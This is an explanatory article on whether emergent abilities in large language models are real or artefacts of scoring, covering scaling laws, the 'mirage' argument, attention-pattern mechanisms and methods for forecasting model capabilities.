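# Whether emergent AI capabilities are steps toward general intelligence or signs of opaque systems that resist oversight

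## What does it mean to call an AI capability emergent?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that predict text. Given a passage, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Successive generations of these models have gained abilities, such as arithmetic, translation and programming, that nobody wrote into them and that their developers often did not foresee. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Some people see them as steps toward general intelligence, while others see a sign that the systems are opaque and hard to oversee. Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergent", which has at least three meanings in the AI literature.

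### How a language model gets its abilities

The program's core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm called backpropagation slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Loss measures the remaining error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

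Developers then train the model further by showing it good answers to instructions and rewarding answers that people prefer. For the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, they also reward correct solutions to problems that the model first works through in writing. The text a model writes before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought.

Scale is the size of the whole training effort, measured in parameters, data or computation. Computation is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so by that rule it was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text.

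Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a formula fitted to that decline is a scaling law. A widely used one has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out.

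People usually care less about a model's loss than about whether it can translate Persian or find a bug. To test such abilities, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that models typically improve smoothly at text prediction but less evenly at individual tasks. It also explains that surprises are to be expected because programmers specify the learning procedure and the general shape of the network, then find out what the trained model can do by testing it.

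### From "More is different" to language models

The philosopher George Henry Lewes used the term in 1877, according to the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The physicist Philip Anderson did the most to establish its modern scientific use. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could work out everything else from those laws. Large collections of particles have properties that nobody would predict by extrapolating from a few particles, so each level of organisation needs its own research. His best example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain it thirty years before anyone did so.

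Ten years after Anderson's essay, the physicist John Hopfield applied the idea to neural networks, proposing that memory could be a collective property of many simple units. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), a report on big general-purpose models, brought the idea to large language models. The report defined emergence as behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed" and, in the same sentence, called it a source of both scientific excitement and anxiety about unintended consequences, so both readings were present from the start.

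Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, objected that this was a definition of self-organisation. Steinhardt preferred to return to Anderson's title and define emergence as a qualitative change that comes from increasing a quantity. A few months later, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt added that some of these changes are sharp and others gradual, and that only the sharp ones should be called "phase transitions", a distinction that much of the later debate lost. Wei and colleagues adopted the general definition and narrowed it to abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

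Anderson was writing about whether knowing the parts of a system is enough to explain how the whole behaves. The definition that caught on in AI is instead based on comparing a small model's test results with a large one's. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other.

### Three senses of the word

Without further qualification, "emergent capability" has the scale sense just described: an ability absent in smaller or earlier models and present in larger or later ones. This definition is easy to apply because it needs only test scores. But whether an ability counts as emergent depends on more than people tend to mention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, includes the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the scoring rule in the definition, and treats "emergence" as a hypothesis to investigate rather than an explanation.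 Wei and colleagues themselves caution that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data can let a smaller model acquire it.

In a second usage, an ability is emergent if nobody trained the model for it, whatever the model's size. The standard example is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. GPT-3 could do this although it was trained only to predict the next token. This definition is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as training for an ability. The web is full of worked sums, legal arguments and chess games, and outsiders rarely know what a given model was trained on, so the training data may contain thousands of examples of an ability that looks spontaneous.

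The strictest definition of emergence comes from the study of complex systems. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word for systems that have reorganised internally so that a new and simpler description predicts what they do. For example, pressure and density are enough to predict how a fluid moves through a pipe, without tracking its molecules. The equivalent for a neural network would be a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour without tracking its billions of parameters. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence incomplete even in this case, partly because a later study described the supposed board model as a large collection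 of separate rules of thumb.

The reorganisation sense requires much more evidence than the other two. Berti and colleagues, who use it as their standard, report that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against it. They also argue that an abrupt curve on a benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as Anderson understood it. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, reaches a similar view. It defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and finds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it.

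### Four properties that come apart

Arguments about emergent capabilities often run four things together:

- Suddenness: the ability goes from near absent to strong over a small increase in scale or training.
- Unpredictability: people could not have said beforehand that it would appear, or when.
- Breadth: it carries over to many kinds of problem.
- Opacity: people cannot explain or foresee what the system does, even with full access to its internals.

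Three-digit addition is among the most cited cases of emergence, but people disagree about where the ability emerges. In the usual figures, which Krakauer and colleagues repeat, GPT-3 models got 1% of sums right at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. By that score the ability arrived suddenly, though whether the scoring method makes it look sudden is a separate dispute. Wei and colleagues list the ability as emerging at 13 billion parameters, while Krakauer and colleagues see only a slight improvement there, before the real jump.

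The ability to add was also a surprise at the time, but it no longer is. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three-digit sums that need no carrying, and the models scored between 98.5% and 100%. None of them had arithmetic training beyond ordinary pre-training. A developer who trains a model of that size today can expect it to be able to add.

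Addition is a narrow ability that pocket calculators also have, and inside the network it carries over only partly even to subtraction. When Baeumel and colleagues identified the hundred neurons most sensitive to each digit position in one 8-billion-parameter model, addition and subtraction shared between 9% and 20% of them.

As for opacity, addition is one of the better understood things a language model does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three mid-sized models add numbers up to 99. The models represent a number a by its size and its position on several circles, using a itself and the pairs cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. Together with the straight line for size, the circles form a kind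 of helix. The models add using a method that nobody designed. They copy the helices for both numbers to the final position in the text, rotate one by the amount of the other, much as one moves the hand of a clock, and read off the answer.

Researchers partly understand how language models do arithmetic, and that understanding has been growing. Baeumel and colleagues found that models adding three-digit numbers use largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. To test this, they had a model compute 347 + 231 (578) but replaced the activity of its units group with activity recorded during 261 + 512 (773). The model answered 573, which combines the hundreds and tens digits of the first sum with the units digit of the second. Across the whole test set, however, such replacements produced exactly the predicted answer in only 51% of cases for the units and 33% for the tens.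 *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) identifies the layer after which the finished sum sits at the last token, but says the field still lacks a full account of how the model settles on its answer.

Three-digit addition appeared suddenly when measured by the usual score, and people did not foresee it at first. But it is a narrow ability, and people can now explain a good part of it.

The emergence of a capability can follow a regular trend across training runs and still be unpredictable in any single run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small models of several sizes, each trained ten times from different random seeds. At the smallest sizes, some runs never learned a simple repetition task. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at scattered points in training, with the larger models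 learning it earlier on average. That trend could be enough for someone forecasting the industry's progress, but not for someone responsible for one particular model.

### The readings

General intelligence, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains at human level or above. Definitions differ, and part of the dispute depends on which one is used. On the progress reading, emergent capabilities are evidence of movement toward general intelligence. The strongest argument for this reading is that training on a single objective, predicting the next token, has produced grammar, translation, arithmetic and code. If these were unrelated skills, each should have needed its own training. Because they keep appearing together, it seems that training builds general problem-solving machinery, in which case the tasks models still fail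 are, as Wei and colleagues put it, "prime candidates for future emergence". Supporters can also cite a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model that was not designed for mathematics disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Park (2026) recounts this result in *Automation Without Understanding* and concedes all that it shows about the machines' ability.

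Park, however, tells it to support the opacity reading, which holds that emergent capabilities are evidence that the systems are poorly understood and hard to oversee. Park writes, "A system that nobody understands is a system that nobody can govern." Oversight here covers testing a model before release, watching it in use and investigating what went wrong, all of which are easier when someone knows what to look for. The argument is that developers choose a training rule that produces abilities they did not ask for and cannot fully explain, and some of those abilities could be dangerous. Tests can hardly rule out an ability, since a better prompt might bring it out later. In 2021 Steinhardt estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a technology.

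The case that emergent capabilities are steps toward general intelligence depends on their breadth, and would be only slightly weaker if they all turned out to have arrived gradually. The case that they are signs of opaque systems that resist oversight depends on their being unpredictable or opaque. Suddenness makes this second concern more urgent because it leaves less warning. The fact that a large model can do something a small one cannot is not enough by itself to support either case.

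That gap leaves room for a third view, that emergence supports neither conclusion. Its defenders, mainly Krakauer and colleagues, argue against the progress reading that a collection of capabilities is not intelligence, any more than a room full of calculators is a mathematician. They can answer the opacity reading by pointing out that emergence makes things easier to understand in the rest of science. Engineers can build bridges without using quantum mechanics because the solid behaviour of steel emerges from it. A network that had reorganised in the strict sense would likewise have a simpler description, so it would be less opaque than its parameter count suggests.

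Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disputes that last step. Havlík thinks language models' abilities are emergent in the full sense used in physics and biology, and that this is why nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons, even though everyone understands the arithmetic each neuron does. The two positions are closer than they look, because Anderson's superconductors also had a simpler description that nobody found for thirty years.

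## Do new capabilities appear suddenly, or do the tests make them look sudden?

The belief that language models gain abilities suddenly goes back mainly to one set of graphs. In 2022 Wei and colleagues gathered published results for five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each model's score on a task against the computation used to train it. Given a prompt with at most a few solved examples, the smaller models did no better than guessing on eight tasks, and the larger ones did much better.

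| Task | Still near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | Smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters); LaMDA at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion) |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Models up to about 10²² FLOP (10 billion) | Models at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP (70 to 280 billion) |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, at up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP | PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (540 billion) |

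When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM used the same basic design but scored above chance once it was large enough.

A jump that looks sudden on these graphs can span a large increase in scale, because the horizontal axis is logarithmic and each model family has only a few points. PaLM's jump on Word in Context, for example, falls between a model with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion, which took about ten times as much computation to train. Nobody knows how performance changes between those two sizes.

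Wei and colleagues also recognized that scoring might be partly responsible. A benchmark that gives a point only for a perfectly correct answer can hide steady improvement in parts of the answer. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that small models were assigning more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps were on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and because those probabilities did not let them predict where a jump would come.

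"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" argues that a model's abilities depend on more than its size, partly because PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Nobody has tested the differences between the models one by one.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the worry about scoring into a general argument. It starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as

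loss = (c/N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. The probability that the model gives to the right token, p = exp(−loss), then rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the right answer is five tokens long and that the benchmark gives a point only if all five are correct. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the model scores a point with probability p⁵. A more forgiving measure would count the wrong tokens, and on average there are 5 × (1 − p) of them.

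| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Loss per token | All five right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 adds three percentage points to the exact-match score, while an equal increase from 0.5 to 0.8 adds thirty. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly in a graph of the third column but improves steadily in a graph of the fourth.

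Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that gets 0.03% of answers completely right succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of a few hundred questions, and readers will conclude that it cannot do the task at all. Gaps in size between the large models also make the rise in scores look steeper than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that mistakes on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

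Multiple-choice questions need a separate argument because the answer is a single letter, so errors cannot compound as they can in longer answers. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise, so a tiny shift in probability can flip a question from wrong to right. This argument seems weaker, because a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average would still rise smoothly if they flipped at different scales. The average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same scale, and the grading rule alone does not explain why they would.

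### Testing the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scored by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer was four or five digits long. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, the jump became a steady improvement. They also generated many more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match.

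They then looked at BIG-Bench as a whole, where at most five of the 39 preferred scoring methods ever showed a possible jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two methods, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. LaMDA's outputs were public, so they could rescore the multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

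The 92% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because if most BIG-Bench results use those two methods anyway, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The rescoring experiments are better evidence because they keep the model's outputs fixed and change only the scoring method. A few jumps will also appear by chance, since roughly 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families give tens of thousands of curves.

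For the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues made abilities appear to emerge in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. One family of small networks got steadily better at reconstructing photographs. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, though not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The researchers write that their paper does not rule out real emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

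### Thresholds that survive a change of scoring

If scoring alone explained the jumps, continuous measures should smooth out all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this with more than 30 models that they trained from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion tokens during training. They plotted scores against pre-training loss rather than model size.

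Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, though smaller models had to train for longer to reach it. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, measured as a geometric mean.

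Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, and the threshold stayed where it was. They also objected that a Brier score can improve smoothly while a model remains unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, where lower is better. The second model looks twice as good, yet neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the LaMDA results show this kind of improvement. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing, though this depends on a guess about how the earlier researchers had scaled the scores.

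A similar objection applies to the probability of the correct answer alone, which Wei and colleagues had found to improve smoothly. A model that learns to reply with a single letter will give more probability to the wrong letters as well as the right one. Performance on a multiple-choice exam depends on the difference between them.

Du and colleagues did find thresholds, however, with scores staying flat until the loss fell to 2.2 and then climbing gradually. Someone watching only the flat part would get no warning that improvement was about to begin. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and tokenization, so it cannot serve as a universal warning threshold.

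### The same model, trained twice

Most scaling graphs show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. Any point on such a graph could come from an unusually lucky or unlucky run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

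In one experiment, researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that could handle the longer sums and one of networks that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where the successful cluster became the larger one.

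On a related counting task, one random seed produced a steep jump with scale and another produced nearly a straight line, with the same data and settings. Anyone who had trained only one network at each size might have concluded that the change was sudden or that it was gradual, depending on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with the loss on whichever token of the answer the network found hardest, a measure with no cutoff. The results still formed two clusters. This challenges the mirage argument, which predicts that such a measure would show gradual change. It also challenges the idea that an ability requires the large scale at which people first notice it. The addition task did require a minimum size, at three layers deep or two attention heads wide, but most networks just above that minimum still failed.

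Repeating a full-size language model's training hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers started from Qwen2.5, a family of language models with public weights. They scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned the required answer format, and the other scored 25% or more. All the runs with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The split again showed up in the loss on the MMLU questions but not in the overall training loss. The ability that appeared suddenly was modest, consisting mostly of replying with a valid option.

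Their grammar experiment is more worrying for anyone who has to rely on a single model. Networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. When 90% of the accompanying sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks averaged about 70% on test sentences that told the two rules apart. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut just as firmly. The larger networks were more consistent but not always right, and averaging their scores across runs would have hidden this split.

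### What changes inside a model

None of these results explains why a network would learn something all at once. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, whose finding about random seeds came up earlier. They studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies, or checkpoints, saved throughout training.

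Like nearly all language models, Pythia is a transformer, a network with components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it, and those weights control how much information flows from each. Together, the weights form an attention pattern. To complete a repeated list of numbers, for example, a model can use one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the matching place in the first copy of the list.

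On that task, the probability a model assigned to the correct next number stayed close to zero for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. Probability is a continuous measure, so a pass mark could not have produced the jump. Over the same interval, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens.

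To find out whether the attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers recorded the later checkpoint's attention patterns on a problem. They then gave the same problem to the earlier checkpoint, which could not yet solve it, and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the recorded patterns, without changing its parameters. This recovered most of the missing performance. It took several heads, and using the recorded patterns in more of them raised the probability of the right answer further. The method also worked for completing patterns and for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

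Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. The experiment supports this, but it goes back only one checkpoint. It shows that the attention patterns were the last missing piece, but not how much of the rest was in place long before.

They also built artificial problems whose patterns they knew in advance. In one, each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits, out of sixteen, was odd or even. Loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped each time the network found the right inputs for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the right inputs, the plateaus vanished and the network learned almost immediately. In another problem, networks learned smoothly when the input was short but made no progress in 10,000 steps when it was longer, even though the rule was the same, and the same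 nudge fixed this.

This plausibly explains both the abruptness and the luck. A network that attends to the wrong places gains little from being partly right, so it has to find the correct pattern by chance, and having more attention heads gives it more tries. But the language models here all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. We don't know whether a skill such as planning a long piece of software develops in the same way. That skill presumably depends on many such patterns, so it could appear to improve much more smoothly.

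### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes how models could learn in jumps even though their loss falls so regularly. It supposes that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. These are called quanta, after the discrete packets of energy in physics. Under this hypothesis, some quanta are useful all the time and others hardly ever, and models learn the most useful ones first.

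Suppose that the k-th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to

1/k^(1+α)

for some positive constant α. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the rest. Adding up the frequencies of all the skills after the n-th gives a total roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, then n grows in proportion to model size N, and the avoidable loss falls as 1/N^α. That is the same form as the parameter term in the scaling law given earlier.

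With α set to 1 for easy arithmetic, learning the 101st skill removes only about 1% of the avoidable loss that remains after the first hundred. The model goes from failing at that skill to succeeding, but the drop in total loss is too small to notice on a graph.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average across all subtasks followed a smooth power law. In the Pythia language models, loss on some individual tokens fell in a single drop between one model size and the next, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting these tokens draws on several skills.

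That explanation is convenient because it lets the theory fit gradual curves as well as abrupt ones. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also tried to identify the skills directly, by grouping predictions that seemed to rely on the same parameters of a very small model. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but this is weak confirmation because the uncertainty is at least 0.2.

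Later theories keep parts of the original model and change others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes networks as learning many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than finishing one before starting the next. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but notes that the original model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The Pythia transplant experiments fit the original model better, at least for simple skills.

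There is also a little direct evidence that a model's behaviour can change abruptly while its loss curve stays smooth. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report an abrupt shift from fragments to recognisable words that did not show up in the loss. This is a single tiny model, however, and the mirage argument may also apply, because producing a word requires getting several characters right at once.

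### What suddenness can decide

The dispute has narrowed considerably since 2023. A jump on a benchmark graph does not by itself show that the model changed abruptly, and the scoring method accounts for most of the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. But small networks do learn some things abruptly, even on measures without a pass mark. A survey by Berti and colleagues likewise concludes that continuous measures remove some of the discontinuities but not others.

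It is still unclear whether the largest models gain capabilities suddenly or the tests only make it look that way. Ordinary benchmark results will not settle this. Doing so would require many training runs at each model size, closely spaced sizes, and access to the checkpoints.

The mirage result is a reason to worry less about one kind of surprise, sudden jumps in ability. Smooth measures give developers a trend to extrapolate, which may help them forecast abilities. But a smooth curve does not explain how a model produces its answers or reveal which abilities people have forgotten to test for. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presented the result more broadly, as a reason to worry less about larger and "unpredictable black-box models".

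People also often need the whole answer to be right. A computer program may not run if one line is wrong, and an attack on a computer system may fail if one step is wrong. In the five-token example, raising the chance of getting each token right from 80% to 95% raises the chance of getting all five right from 33% to 77%. An overseer who cares about complete success has to deal with that increase, even if the improvement per token was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this by saying that the best measure depends on what people want from it.

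A real jump in ability does not mean that a system is opaque. The list-copying ability in Pythia appears abruptly, but researchers can identify the attention heads responsible and make the ability appear earlier by intervening on them.

A sudden jump doesn't show that a capability is broad either, and the case for seeing emergent capabilities as steps toward general intelligence depends on breadth. Copying a list is a very narrow skill, yet it appears suddenly. By contrast, models improved steadily from the start on eight of Du and colleagues' twelve benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense.

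## Can developers predict what their next model will be able to do?

A developer has to commit money and computing capacity to a large model long before anyone can test it, so researchers train small models and extrapolate from them. Their forecasts of the large model's loss can be very accurate, but their forecasts of its scores on existing benchmarks are much less dependable. Nobody has a method for forecasting abilities that no one has thought to test.

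### Forecasting loss

Loss forecasts use the scaling law from earlier:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unavoidable error, A/N^α is the extra error from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on only D tokens. Researchers train many small models, find the five constants that best fit the measured losses, then put in the N and D of the model they plan to build.

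The formula also helps a developer to divide a fixed budget. Pre-training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point moving a little computation from one to the other gains nothing. If a developer always keeps that balance, the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where C is the total computation. If α and β were both 0.3, for example, ten times as much computation would remove about 29% of the avoidable loss.

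The best recent demonstration comes from Marin, a group that develops language models in the open. It trained a series of models called Delphi using the same recipe and compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to the documentation for one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 1/300 as much computation as the training run.

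Forecasts this accurate require careful experiments. The two most influential studies of scaling laws disagreed about whether parameters should grow faster than data, and developers who followed the earlier one trained their models on too little text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) identify poor tuning as the main reason why laws fitted to small models fail. Every training run has settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, that researchers choose by trial and error. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not fit a usable law. A law was visible with 64 combinations, but they needed 256 to fit one accurately. Smaller models are harder to tune, as only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Even with good tuning,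 small errors in the fitted constants cause larger forecast errors the further developers extrapolate.

The formula itself may also need work. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement, called Farseer, that fits measured losses significantly better.

### From loss to a benchmark score

Du and colleagues found that, within limits, loss determines ability for models trained on the same data. The link is much weaker between models trained on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. The models' ranking by loss on web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking on the benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So a developer who changes the training data between generations can't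 rely on a loss forecast alone to predict what the next model will be able to do.

Even when the data stay the same, scores on single tasks often don't follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, or were too noisy to show a trend. Trends on the same benchmark could also differ between projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one project but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and a somewhat different set-up.

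The 39% is the share of tasks with a curve that someone could extrapolate, not the share of forecasts that succeed. It comes from existing data on fairly small models, and the researchers acknowledge that better methods could improve on it. Averages over many tasks are smoother than individual scores, but they are little help in predicting one dangerous skill.

Predicting whether a model will be able to do a task is hardest when every smaller model scores zero on it. Those scores fit many different curves, some of which rise steeply just beyond the largest model tested while others stay flat.

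One forecasting method, from 2024, is to improve small models at the task by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further, on varying amounts of material from the task itself. The small models then score above zero, and researchers fit a curve to the scores that includes the amount of extra training as a variable. Setting that amount to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without the extra training.

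Another is to make the task easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the models part of a worked solution, such as its opening lines or the full text with some words hidden. They call the amount of help H, where 0 is the ordinary benchmark, and find that accuracy rises smoothly with both H and scale. Leaving out the terms that allow for a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

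accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

Here C is the logarithm (to base 10) of the training computation or the number of parameters. The formula treats help and scale as interchangeable. If β₂ were twice β₁, for instance, raising H from 0 to 1 would have the same effect as multiplying the training computation by 100. Results from small models with hints therefore help predict how large models will perform without them, and setting H to 0 gives that forecast.

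Across five model families and three benchmarks, hinted forecasts of the largest model's accuracy had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary curve fitted to the unhinted scores. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would get nearly 100% on a mathematics competition. The model scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

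Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a third kind of hint on Delphi, in which a stronger model with access to the solution influences the choice of each token. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the school mathematics score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute, and came within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. Luck in training affected these forecasts too. Their average error was 10.2 points with a single training run for most model sizes, and averaging over several runs reduced it to 3.3.

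Hints only work for problems that somebody has already solved. The main comparison also leaves out families in which every model scored zero, although these would have been a useful check for false alarms.

### Finer measures and learned forecasts

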